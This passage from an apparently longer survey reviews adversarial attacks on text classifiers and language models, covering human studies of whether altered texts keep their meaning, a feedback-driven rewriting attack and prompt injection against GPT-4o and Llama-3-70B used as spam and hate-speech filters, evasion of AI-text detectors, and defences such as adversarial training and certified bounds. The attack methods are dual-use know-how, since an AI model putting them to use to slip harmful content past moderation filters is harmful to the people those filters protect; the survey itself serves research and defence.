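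RobTest makes at least 100 altered versions of every text at each strength of change and computes two scores. The average score is the share of versions that the classifier labels correctly. The worst-case score is the share of texts for which it labels every version correctly. If the classifier correctly labels 99 of a text's 100 versions, that text counts as 0.99 in the average score and 0 in the worst-case score. The average score reflects what an ordinary user who makes typos will experience, while the worst-case score reflects what a persistent attacker can achieve.

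The next table gives both scores for RoBERTa on film-review sentences with malicious typos. Without typos, its accuracy was 95.3%. "Random" attacks put typos anywhere, while "guided" ones use the classifier's probabilities to pick important words.

| | Lightest change | Twice as strong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average | 90.1% | 84.5% | 82.7% |
| Random, worst case | 35.5% | 13.5% | 21.4% |
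| Guided, average | 71.7% | 60.0% | 63.8% |
| Guided, worst case | 66.3% | 45.0% | 49.8% |

Guided typos do more damage on average, but random ones are more likely to include at least one version that fools the classifier, so an attack with more information is not always the harsher test. Chen and colleagues suggest that guided attacks keep changing the same few words, which makes their attempts less varied.

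Instead of filtering out doubtful texts, RobTest gives heavily altered texts less weight. It starts with the score θ₁ at the strongest change and works towards the weakest:

V₁ = θ₁, Vₜ = βVₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ.

With β = 0.5, the score for the lightest change has a weight of one half, the next a quarter, and so on. For random typos in the worst case, the first two terms add up to 35.5/2 + 13.5/4, or 21.1, and the five stronger settings add only 0.3. Chen and colleagues write that a smaller β puts more emphasis on heavily altered texts, but in their formula it puts less emphasis on them.

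They chose this weighting because the amount of change predicted human judgments of validity better than sentence similarity, grammar errors or perplexity did. That tendency holds on average, but the inserted "not" is still a very small change. The framework also covers only attacks up to the sentence level. None of its eight tests rewrites a paragraph or changes the order of events, so a classifier could do well on all of them and still fail when an attacker rearranges a story.

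## Whether the altered text keeps its meaning

A success rate counts changed labels, but a changed label is the classifier's mistake only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. Attack designers usually say that it is. Jin and colleagues, for example, wrote that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label a human would give. Later estimates of how many TextFooler texts are valid range from about 4% to 93%, mostly because researchers asked different questions. Some asked whether each changed word kept the meaning, and others asked only whether a review still sounded positive or negative.

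### Asking readers about meaning

Morris and colleagues tested whether attacks preserve meaning by having crowd workers rate 100 successful adversarial texts for each combination of attack and dataset, with ten ratings per text. The workers saw the original and altered versions side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

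When workers rated whether the altered texts kept their meaning, TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. Both scores are below the minimum average of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues require. For example, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

Morris and colleagues warn that people asked how "similar" two texts are tend to give high ratings because the texts share most of their words. Even with the better-worded question, the workers often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten picked the most common answer.

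The strict constraints cut TextFooler's success rate by more than 70 percentage points. Workers on average agreed, or very nearly agreed, that text altered under these constraints kept its meaning.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had crowd workers judge one replacement at a time. For each of four attacks, ten workers rated each of 100 word pairs, and five rated each of 100 replacements shown in a short stretch of text. Workers rated their agreement that the change preserves the meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

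| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5 in context | Estimated share of valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

The last column is a calculation, not a rating. Hauser and colleagues call a text valid only if every replacement in it is acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) is the share of successful texts with i replacements, then

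P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) qⁱ.

With q = 0.24, a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has a 5.8% chance, and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Most attacks change several words, so very few of the altered texts are valid.

The formula assumes that replacements succeed or fail independently. Hauser and colleagues argue that the true figures are probably even lower, partly because readers object more when several words have changed. But the figures could also be higher, because some texts contain more words with good synonyms than others. Suppose 48% of replacements are acceptable in half of all texts and none are acceptable in the other half. The average is still 24%, but 11.5% of texts with two replacements are now valid, twice what the formula gives. The estimates are therefore rough, but probably not by enough for the attacks to meet this standard.

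TextFooler's sentence-similarity filter, as implemented, compares each new version of a text only with the previous one. When Hauser and colleagues instead compared every version with the original, at the same threshold, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews.

### How many replacements are synonyms

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) sorted all 26,600 replaced words in 4,140 news items that PWWS had altered to fool a BERT classifier. The sorting was automatic, with no human raters. A program predicted the sense of each original word, and WordNet supplied the synonyms for that sense.

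Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense. Another 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense, and 3.8% were other forms of the same word.

These percentages depend on the program identifying the right sense, which it will not always do. WordNet also makes fine distinctions between senses, so a reader might accept some replacements that it lists under another sense. Still, the low share is consistent with Hauser and colleagues' results, in which raters accepted 13% of PWWS's replacements in context.

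Other sources of candidates did no better. Of the 30 candidates per word from the counter-fitted vectors that TextFooler uses, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in the wrong sense. For a masked language model, the averages were 0.08 and 0.36. Most of the rest were neither antonyms nor forms of the original word. Chiang and Lee regard nearly all of these as invalid but did not have people check them.

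Chiang and Lee tested word-vector similarity, a filter meant to remove bad replacements. They measured how well it separates right-sense synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.98 against antonyms but only 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms. It scored 0.43 against other forms of the same word, so a stricter threshold tends to keep "films" as a replacement for "film" and reject real synonyms.

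This affects the strict version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues built. One of its successes changes "Skip the film" to "Skip the films". Its grammar checker should catch the wrong forms, but when Chiang and Lee corrupted an average of 4.37 verbs per news item, the checker found only 0.97 errors. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes the general problem that an altered text may have fooled the constraint as well as the classifier. So the success rates of 5% to 15% that remained under strict constraints still include some bad texts.

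### Asking readers for the label

By definition, an adversarial example must keep its correct label, but details of its meaning may change. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested this with 378 participants and over 3,000 original and altered reviews of films and businesses, each up to 50 words long. Nine word-level attacks produced the altered texts. Participants saw one text at a time, labelled it positive or negative, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they saw pairs of texts and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning was preserved.

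The table gives the results for seven of the attacks. "Genetic" is a faster version of GeneticAttack.

| Texts | Original label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
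| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |

Across all nine attacks, participants gave 71.9% of the altered texts their original label. TextFooler's texts did not do significantly worse than unaltered texts on this measure, although their meaning score was mediocre. The two results can differ because a review can lose much of its content and still be clearly negative.

The three attacks that take candidate words from a masked language model did worse. These candidates may include words with the opposite meaning. For BAE and CLARE, participants matched the original label only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. The result for CLARE is again far below the 83% that Xu and colleagues found on film reviews.

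In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had 43 crowd workers attack a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier. After three practice tasks, the workers replaced single words in 170 film reviews, with instructions to preserve meaning and grammar. They could see which words mattered most to the classifier and how its confidence changed after each round.

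The human participants changed the classifier's label for 48.8% of the reviews. In a practice task without the rules about meaning and grammar, they had succeeded 86% of the time. Their successful attacks took 10.9 queries on average, whereas some automatic attacks needed thousands.

Two groups of 120 people then rated the altered reviews on five-point scales, one group for sentiment and the other for naturalness. An average of 3.55 people rated each text. Only 58% of the human attackers' successful reviews had kept their sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's. Perhaps the workers, who could see the classifier's confidence, changed the words that most affected its prediction. They introduced fewer grammatical errors than most of the automatic attacks, but their reviews mostly read no more naturally.

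### Correcting a success rate

An attack's valid success rate is its success rate multiplied by the share of its successful texts that readers judge valid. If the reported success rate is 90% and readers judge 40% of the successful texts valid, the valid success rate is 0.90 × 0.40, or 36%. If the 40% comes from a sample of 100 texts, its margin of error is about 10 points, so the valid success rate could be between 27% and 45%.

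Here is the same calculation for Mozes and colleagues' results, with the product in the last column.

| Attacker | Labels changed | Sentiment kept | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| GeneticAttack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| Particle swarm | 100.0% | 82% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |

On full film reviews, TextFooler's corrected success rate depends on what the altered text must preserve. The attack remains very effective if only the sentiment has to survive. If every replacement has to preserve meaning, almost none of its successes would count, based on Hauser and colleagues' estimate of 4%.

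Readers also make mistakes on unaltered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants mislabelled 11.2% of them. With two labels and a reader error rate e, the observed share of matching labels is v(1 − e) + (1 − v)e, where v is the true share of texts that kept their label. Solving for v gives

v = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e).

For all nine attacks together, v is (0.719 − 0.112) / 0.776, or about 78% instead of 72%. It is 57% for BAE and 96% for TextFooler. The formula assumes that readers misread altered texts no more often than originals. This is doubtful, because participants rated altered texts less clear (2.60 out of 4) than originals (3.44).

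The multiplication can also understate how well an attack works, because it counts every invalid success as a failure. An attacker who rejected the invalid text might have found a valid one by searching further. Morris and colleagues tested this directly by running the attack again with better constraints, though such a test is reliable only if the constraints are sound.

### What readers notice

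A text can keep its label and still look wrong. Morris and colleagues showed workers 100 original film-review sentences mixed with 100 that TextFooler had altered, and collected ten judgments on each. The workers thought a computer had altered 57% of the TextFooler sentences and 19% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues got similar figures, 60% and 21%. When their participants suspected that a text had been altered, they identified 45% of the changed words.

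Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that grammatical errors made readers less suspicious, but this result looks reversed. Their questionnaire asked whether a text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" means no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting an error, then readers actually suspected 73% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 45% of those they found grammatical, as one would expect. The same mistake would also explain why the attacks that added the most errors in side-by-side comparisons seemed to add the fewest when readers saw the texts alone.

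Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Crowd workers rated 603 film-review sentences and four altered versions of each. Most texts received one rating. The originals averaged 2.05 and the altered texts 2.42. The average was 2.24 for TextFooler, 2.55 for an attack that adds typos, and 2.68 for BAE.

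These differences are small. Workers gave a 4 or 5 to only 27% of altered texts and 17% of originals. Tonni and colleagues point out that if any score above 1 counts as suspicion, the share of altered texts rated suspicious rises to 71%, closer to what Dyrmishi and colleagues found. But the share of originals also rises, to 61%, so the gap is only 10 points, compared with 39 in the earlier study. The two studies also differ on whether BAE's or TextFooler's texts look more suspicious. Of 315 texts with three ratings each, only 43 got the same score from all three workers, so suspicion depends heavily on the reader.

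Automatic similarity measures did not predict suspicion; the strongest correlation among the eleven tested was −0.14. Tonni and colleagues therefore trained a model on the human ratings and added it to TextFooler as a constraint. In 18 of 23 pairs, most raters picked the constrained version as the more human one. The pairs were chosen because the model had scored TextFooler's original version as especially suspicious.

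Having a large language model rate texts would cost much less than paying a crowd. Tonni and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the same kind of texts on the same scale, with three worked examples in the prompt. It was better at detecting altered texts than at predicting how suspicious people would find them, so it is a poor substitute for human readers here. They used a 2023 version, and newer models' ratings may be closer to people's. The test also measured suspicion, not whether the texts kept their meaning. Researchers who want to use a language model to judge meaning should first compare its answers with human answers on the same kind of attack, especially if a language model also wrote the altered texts.

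### Whether an attack needs natural text

Chen, Gao and colleagues, the group behind RobTest, argued in 2022 that adversarial text does not have to be imperceptible. As Tonni and colleagues summarise the argument, someone who wants to get an offensive post past a filter needs readers to understand the insult, but it doesn't matter if they notice that the wording was altered. Similarly, a spammer who sends a million messages can profit even if most recipients notice the odd phrasing, as long as a few reply.

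Dyrmishi and colleagues disagree when it comes to systems whose output people read. A false news story full of clumsy substitutions may get past the detector but convince nobody. Tonni and colleagues make the same point about fake reviews, which other customers have to believe, and phishing emails, whose recipients have often learned to look for bad grammar.

Both sides are right about their own cases, because how natural a text must look depends on what the attacker wants from its readers. But an attack must preserve the text's true label whatever the attacker's goal, because otherwise there is no error to count. For example, a filter is correct to let through an insult so garbled that it no longer offends anyone.

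Adversarial texts do not need to deceive readers when researchers use them to improve a classifier, and Zhang and colleagues accept noticeable errors only for this purpose. Researchers can still learn from an invalid text what a classifier relies on. Hauser and colleagues found that the words TextFooler replaced in news items had a median of 736 occurrences in the training data, while the replacements had a median of 18. The original words were most typical of the correct topic 67% of the time, and the replacements 25%. The classifier evidently relied on word frequencies, whether or not the altered sentences made sense.

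Chiang and Lee object that such texts are not reasonable inputs and so should not count as evidence of vulnerability. Their objection is strongest when the alteration has changed the correct label. For example, a classifier that labels the "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" negative has made no mistake. If the alteration has made the text meaningless, a confident label is a fault, but it is the excessive stability measured in the scrambling experiments and should be counted separately.

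### Above the level of words

Researchers know much less about validity when an attack changes more than single words. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only word replacement, and Tonni and colleagues left out phrase-level and paraphrase attacks. Morris and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody yet knew how BERT would perform on paraphrases that strictly preserve meaning and grammar.

Most of the available ratings come from the designers of each attack, and they do not show that rewriting sentences preserves meaning better than replacing words. Xu and Veeramachaneni's fluent sentence rewrites lost the sentiment of film reviews more often than TextFooler's word replacements did, although rewritten news articles mostly kept their topic. PLAT's phrase replacements kept the sentiment of restaurant reviews far more often than they kept the reviews' meaning.

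There is even less evidence about whether changes of order preserve meaning. Most raters in Kabra and colleagues' survey gave shuffled essays lower marks, but nobody has run a similar survey for the attacks on sentiment or topic described here. Highlighting the differences helped raters judge changes to single words, but it would be of little use for a story with the same sentences in a new order. A better test would give the original to one group of readers and the reordered version to another, then ask both groups to label the text and say what happened in it. For the restaurant review, the second question could be whether anyone dealt with the cold soup.

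## Which classifiers and defences hold up

Fine-tuned encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa do poorly against word-level attacks such as TextFooler. To make a classifier more robust, a developer can try using a larger model, training on attacked texts, filtering inputs before classification, or seeking a mathematical guarantee of robustness.

### BERT, RoBERTa and Flan-T5

Gidatkar and colleagues' RoBERTa model withstood BERT-Attack on seven texts. They reported the same perfect result against TextFooler for Flan-T5, which writes its answers as text.

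An attack that works on 35% of texts would fail on seven in a row about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ = 0.049), so seven failures do not rule out a serious weakness. Flan-T5 and RoBERTa also each faced only one attack. Flan-T5 classified only 35% of the texts correctly before the attack, and the paper gives RoBERTa's original accuracy as 35% in one table and 20% in another. The test is therefore no reason to prefer either model to BERT.

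### Large language models as classifiers

A developer can also ask a large language model for a label instead of training a classifier. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as classifiers, using texts that the models had correctly labelled as spam, hateful, toxic or fake news.

The paper's main attack, Dynamic Deceptor, uses language models to explain the victim classifier's label, turn that explanation into instructions, rewrite the text, and score how similar the new version is to the original. If the label stays the same or the similarity is too low, the attack uses this feedback to try again, for up to eight rounds. It needs only the victim's labels and cost about 7 cents per text with GPT-4o.

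The table gives its success rates. The last two columns show a prompt injection attack, which adds text meant to make the model ignore its task and give the attacker's answer.

| Task | Llama-3-70B, attacked with Llama | Llama-3-70B, attacked with GPT-4o | GPT-4o, attacked with GPT-4o | Injection on Llama-3-70B | Injection on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 63.5% | 53.1% | 51.5% | 38.1% | 0% |
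| Other spam | 61.3% | 47.8% | 47.4% | 67.3% | 0.7% |
| Hate speech | 98.9% | 93.1% | 96.8% | 100% | 2.2% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 53.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 0% |
| Fake news | 100% | 60.9% | 65.5% | 100% | 5.8% |

GPT-4o resisted injection far better than Llama-3-70B. Sultana and colleagues attribute this to its training, which prioritises the developer's instructions over a user's text. The two models were about equally weak against rewriting. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, their results differed by less than 5 percentage points on every task except toxic comments, where Llama held up better.

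Llama looks much weaker in the first column. Some of the difference between the first two columns may come from lenient judging, because in the first Llama also judged whether each rewrite was similar enough to the original. It tended to rate pairs as either very different or similar, with nothing in between. In a simpler version of the attack, it gave high similarity scores to rewrites that contained only fragments of the original spam.

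An older attack, in which a language model added typos, swapped in synonyms or paraphrased the text without feedback from the victim model, succeeded on at most 1.2% of texts. Both models therefore tolerate unguided changes, but they may still be vulnerable to a word-level search, which Sultana and colleagues did not try.

The high success rates should be discounted heavily because some altered texts may no longer fit their original labels. Sultana and colleagues read the altered texts and found hateful and toxic posts that had become less aggressive, spam with a placeholder instead of the link or phone number, and fake news with invented scenarios added. Without human labels for the altered texts, nobody can tell how much of the 96.8% success rate on hate speech would remain after excluding texts whose correct label had changed.

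The same problem affects their results on transfer. They gave the successful texts to other classifiers, most of them much smaller, and between 68% and 100% of the texts fooled these as well, with the figure reaching 100% for hate speech. The classifiers may share weaknesses, but the texts may also have lost their hateful content, in which case any competent classifier would stop flagging them.

One of their examples is more convincing evidence of a weakness. A public classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.966 to a sentence telling people that a certain insult is inappropriate, evidently because the sentence contained the insult. A classifier that reacts so strongly to a single word will flag harmless sentences that quote it, and may also miss threats worded without it.

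### When the list of labels is not fixed

The definition of an attack assumes that the victim returns one label from a fixed list, but many systems don't. A multi-label classifier may assign a text one emotion or four, and a language model asked to choose between "joy", "love" and "anger" may answer "happy". *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents TDOA, an attack designed for both cases.

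TDOA first collects the victim classifier's labels for 50 texts. It turns each text and its labels into a vector, sorts the vectors into three clusters, and trains a substitute classifier to predict the cluster. The clusters give the substitute a fixed list of labels, which the victim lacks, and labels such as "joy", "love" and "happy" should end up in the same cluster. The attack then replaces words to push the substitute towards the cluster furthest from the original text, and relies on the same replacements changing the victim's answer too.

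For multi-label classifiers, Wang and colleagues measure success by the share of original labels that disappear:

1 − |original labels ∩ new labels| / |original labels|.

The score is the share of labels that the attack removes, so it is 2/3 if "joy, surprise, love" becomes "joy". It is 0 if the attack only adds a wrong label, as in "joy, surprise, love, anger". On tweets, one altered version per text removed 42% of the labels from a BERT classifier's output and 53% from that of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

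The next table uses the study's results to compare encoders directly with large language models. It gives attack success rates on film-review sentences with five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive". None of the attacks had access to the victim's own probabilities. CE Attack is based on asking a model how confident it is, and Emoji-attack adds sequences of emojis.

| Attack | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
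|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack (word replacement) | 20.3% | 17.9% | 31.1% | 30.5% |
| Emoji-attack | 17.2% | 16.5% | 49.6% | 45.3% |
| CE Attack | 42.8% | 31.6% | 55.6% | 66.8% |
| TDOA, one version per text | 50.6% | 42.5% | 32.0% | 50.8% |
| TDOA, best of five versions | 82.7% | 76.8% | 56.1% | 80.7% |

Three of the four attacks did better against the language models than against the encoders, and the newer GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable to TDOA than GPT-4o was. The table omits two other attacks because their results for GPT-4.1 match those on a different dataset to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

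The figures for the language models are probably too high, though. An attack counts as successful if the model's answer changes at all, even from "joy" to "happy", or from "positive" to "very positive", on which two readers might easily disagree. A language model can also give different answers to the same text. A fair test would first match each answer to the list of allowed labels, then resubmit the unaltered texts and subtract the changes that happen anyway.

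Even so, the results don't support the idea that a bigger model solves the problem. The victim models in these two studies date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may do better or worse.

### Typos, synonyms and paraphrases against the same detectors

Studies use different target classifiers, texts and scores, so comparing their results cannot show which level of attack is most dangerous. *DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem for AI-text detectors by applying several kinds of change to the same collection of machine-written abstracts, news, stories and reviews.

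The table gives the AUROC of three detectors that need no labelled examples. Log-likelihood is the average log-probability that a language model assigns to the words of a text. Binoculars compares the predictions of two language models.

| Change to the machine text | Log-likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Characters (DeepWordBug) | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
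| Words (TextFooler) | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Characters and words (TextBugger) | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Paraphrase by DIPPER | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Polishing by a language model | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Wu and colleagues call TextBugger a sentence-level attack, but it edits characters and words, so only the last three rows cover rewriting attacks.

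Small edits such as typos and strange synonyms weakened these detectors far more than DIPPER or polishing did. The detectors treat improbable words as a sign of a human author, and these edits add such words, while a fluent paraphrase by a language model still consists of probable ones. When Wu and colleagues made the same kinds of edits to the human texts instead, the log-likelihood detector's AUROC rose from 0.89 to almost 1, which fits this explanation.

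Back-translation reduced the classifiers' performance more than any other change, but it also damaged the texts. In one published example, an explanation that one mathematical operator is the inverse of another became "the countdowner counts", which a student could not hand in.

DIPPER was surprisingly harmless in DetectRL, given that it nearly disabled DetectGPT in Krishna and colleagues' tests. Those tests used different texts and language models, and a strict threshold instead of AUROC, so DetectRL's results don't show that DIPPER can be ignored.

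RoBERTa detectors trained on labelled examples of each change scored above 0.99 in every row. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that trained detectors are robust. But they tested altered human texts separately, so the detectors in this test may have learned to recognise typos and clumsy synonyms instead of machine writing. The machine texts also come from 2023 language models, so Jabarian and Imas's 2025 audit of commercial detectors is a better guide to current products.

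### Training on attacked texts

Adversarial training adds altered texts with their original labels to the training data. It often protects only against the kind of attack used in training, as happened with Jia and Liang's retrained reading system.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) measured how much carries over in models that give a text a score instead of a label. These were retrievers, which search for passages that answer a question; rerankers, which sort those passages; and reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers. The study attacked no ordinary text classifier, but its results are relevant to classification because a score with a threshold is a two-label classifier.

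For most of the attacks, an altered text x′ should not score higher than the original x. The training therefore adds a penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = w × max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²,

where s is the score and w sets the strength. If a word swap raises a passage from 0.2 to 0.5, the penalty is 0.09w. If the swap lowers the score, there is no penalty.

The next table gives results for the reranker. In the two swap attacks, the attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first. HotFlip chooses the new words by gradient, and the other attack takes them from a masked language model. The columns give the average number of steps this took, counting failed attacks as 512. In the injection attack, the attacker adds an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage and succeeds if the score goes up.

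| Training | Steps: HotFlip | Steps: masked language model | Injection succeeds | Ranking quality on normal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| With HotFlip swaps | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| With injected text | 52 | 83 | 0.2% | 61.9 |
| With paraphrases | 55 | 88 | 21.1% | 62.3 |
| Combined, without paraphrases | 151 | 116 | 0.3% | 62.4 |

Training on one kind of word swap helped against the other, but not against injected sentences. Training on injected text almost eliminated that weakness but made word-swap attacks slightly easier. In the reward model, training on injected text also helped against word swaps, so the effect depends partly on the model.

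Paraphrase training, which taught the model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores, hardly helped against the other attacks. Tamber and colleagues did not use paraphrases as an attack, so their experiment doesn't show whether this training protects against someone who searches for a damaging paraphrase.

On normal text, the combined training improved ranking quality from 61.5 to 62.4 in the reranker and from 57.0 to 57.7 in the retriever, and it lowered the reward model's accuracy only from 63.3% to 62.9%. The main drawback is the computation needed to generate the attacks during training.

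Swaps from a masked language model still succeeded more than 90% of the time after every kind of training. Tamber and colleagues chose a very large attack budget because a smaller one would have made the models look more robust than they were. But a passage with 88 edits may have become partly relevant to the question, which would justify a higher score.

### Retraining after deployment

Attackers change their methods once a classifier is in use, and the obvious response is to retrain it with the new texts. Lowd and Meek's spam filters recovered almost completely after retraining when spammers kept using the same words.

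DetectRL is a harder test because it covers every combination of training attack and test attack. The table shows the F1 score of a RoBERTa detector, which combines precision with the share of machine-written texts caught. A detector that labelled every text machine-written would score about 67% here.

| Machine texts in training | Paraphrased | Typos and synonyms | Mixed from several authors |
|---|---|---|---|
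| Unaltered | 94.9% | 64.3% | 89.1% |
| Paraphrased | 98.3% | 78.8% | 89.4% |
| Typos and synonyms | 91.5% | 98.7% | 91.4% |
| Mixed from several authors | 91.9% | 95.3% | 93.6% |

A detector trained on unaltered machine texts did no better on edited texts than a detector that flags everything. Training on texts with typos and synonym swaps fixed this almost completely, but reduced the score on paraphrases from 94.9% to 91.5%. A developer would normally add these examples to the old ones, which should limit this loss.

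A change in the language model that writes the texts can harm a detector as much as an attack can. The same kind of detector, trained on texts by GPT-3.5, scored only 62.9% on texts by Claude. A developer who retrains only after a known attack would miss this decline, so the detector also needs regular tests on texts from new models.

### Filters that look for altered texts

A filter can try to recognise attacked texts and send them to a human moderator. Word-level attacks such as TextFooler often produce texts with high perplexity and rare words. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* replaces the rare words with common ones of similar meaning and treats a large change in the classifier's confidence as a sign of an attack.

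Two detectors tested by Sultana and colleagues missed most fluently rewritten texts. A perplexity filter, set to flag 1% of ordinary texts, missed at least 91% of the texts rewritten by Dynamic Deceptor on every task. A language model asked to spot the attacks caught every successful prompt injection with no false alarms, but it missed at least 95% of the rewritten texts and wrongly flagged 6% to 31% of the unaltered ones.

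Attackers can also try to cause false alarms. Rusert's RedHerring attack alters a text so that the filter reports an attack while the classifier still labels it correctly. Moderators who check enough of these reports and find nothing wrong may start to ignore the filter.

### Rewriting the input first

An adversarial example often depends on its exact wording, and a language model can change that wording before the text reaches the classifier. This defence could in principle work against typos, synonyms and paraphrases. For example, simplifying each claim weakened Bethany and colleagues' rewriting attack on fact-checking systems.

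Wang and colleagues tested two such defences against TDOA, with one altered version per text. The first defence has GPT-4o paraphrase the input, and the second adds a warning about possible attacks to the prompt.

| Texts | Victim | No defence | Warning | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in tweets | GPT-4o | 40.8% | 34.0% | 21.4% |
| Emotions in tweets | GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 45.6% | 36.0% |
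| Film-review sentences | GPT-4o | 32.0% | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| Film-review sentences | GPT-4.1 | 50.8% | 46.6% | 44.3% |

Paraphrasing worked better than the warning in every case, but on film reviews it reduced the attack's success only slightly. A paraphrase tends to keep the meaning of a badly chosen synonym, so it will not help if that meaning caused the wrong label.

Sultana and colleagues found that paraphrasing restored the correct label for 16% to 25% of the spam that Dynamic Deceptor had altered, and for 10% or less of the hateful, toxic and fake texts. They explain that language models avoid writing offensive text, so the paraphrase often removes what made a post hateful. This would also happen to hateful posts that nobody had altered, so the defence could help them get past the filter.

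Such side effects on normal texts can easily outweigh the benefit. If 100 of 10,000 tweets are attacks like those in the first row, paraphrasing reduces the successful ones from about 41 to 21. But if it also causes new errors on more than 0.2% of the other 9,900 tweets, the classifier makes more mistakes with the defence than without it. Wang and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy when normal texts are paraphrased, so their results do not show whether the defence is worth using.

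### Guarantees from bounds

Any existing defence may fail against an attack that nobody has tried. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a text will alter the label the classifier gives it. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate.

The idea is easiest to follow with a classifier that adds up one weight per word. It favours "positive" for the restaurant review by a margin of 1.5, and ten of the review's words have five permitted replacements each. If no replacement can reduce the margin by more than 0.12, all ten together can reduce it by at most 1.2. That leaves a margin of at least 0.3, so all 60 million versions are certain to be labelled "positive", and there is no need to run the classifier on each one.

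For a neural network, interval bound propagation replaces each word's vector with a box containing the vectors of all its permitted replacements. It then computes lower and upper bounds on the value of each unit in the next layer, and repeats this up to the output. If the lower bound on the correct label's score exceeds the upper bound on every other label's score, the text is certified as robust to those replacements.

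The boxes also contain many points that match no word, and the ranges get wider with every layer, so a text without a certificate may still be safe. Zhang and colleagues' paper on the certified defence Text-CRS lists restrictions on network size and low accuracy on large datasets as the main drawbacks of these methods.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit the output's movement in another way. They compute a number Mⱼ that the slope of an output F with respect to input number j can never exceed, and a number Tⱼₖ that limits how fast the slopes themselves can change. If a word replacement changes the inputs by δ, then

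|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

With a single input, M = 2, T = 1 and δ = 0.3, the output can move by at most 0.6 + 0.045 = 0.645. If the scores of two labels are 1.5 apart and each can move by at most 0.645, their order cannot change. Training adds the sums of all M and T to the loss, which favours networks whose outputs change slowly and smoothly.

On a Yahoo dataset, Bouri and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 90.7%, about 23.4% better than GBM, an earlier method that uses only M. They describe accuracy on unaltered text as competitive.

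However, the second sum in the formula does not strengthen the guarantee. If M limits the slope at every point between x and x′, the first sum is already a valid limit by the mean value theorem. In the example, M alone gives 0.6, which is tighter than 0.645. The improvement over GBM would therefore have to come from the effect of T on training.

The method covers LSTMs and CNNs but not BERT, and its guarantee applies only to replacements from a fixed set of nearby words. An attacker who takes suggestions from a masked language model may choose words outside that set, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Bouri and colleagues themselves call it unrealistic to assume that a defender knows the attacker's synonyms.

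### Guarantees from random noise

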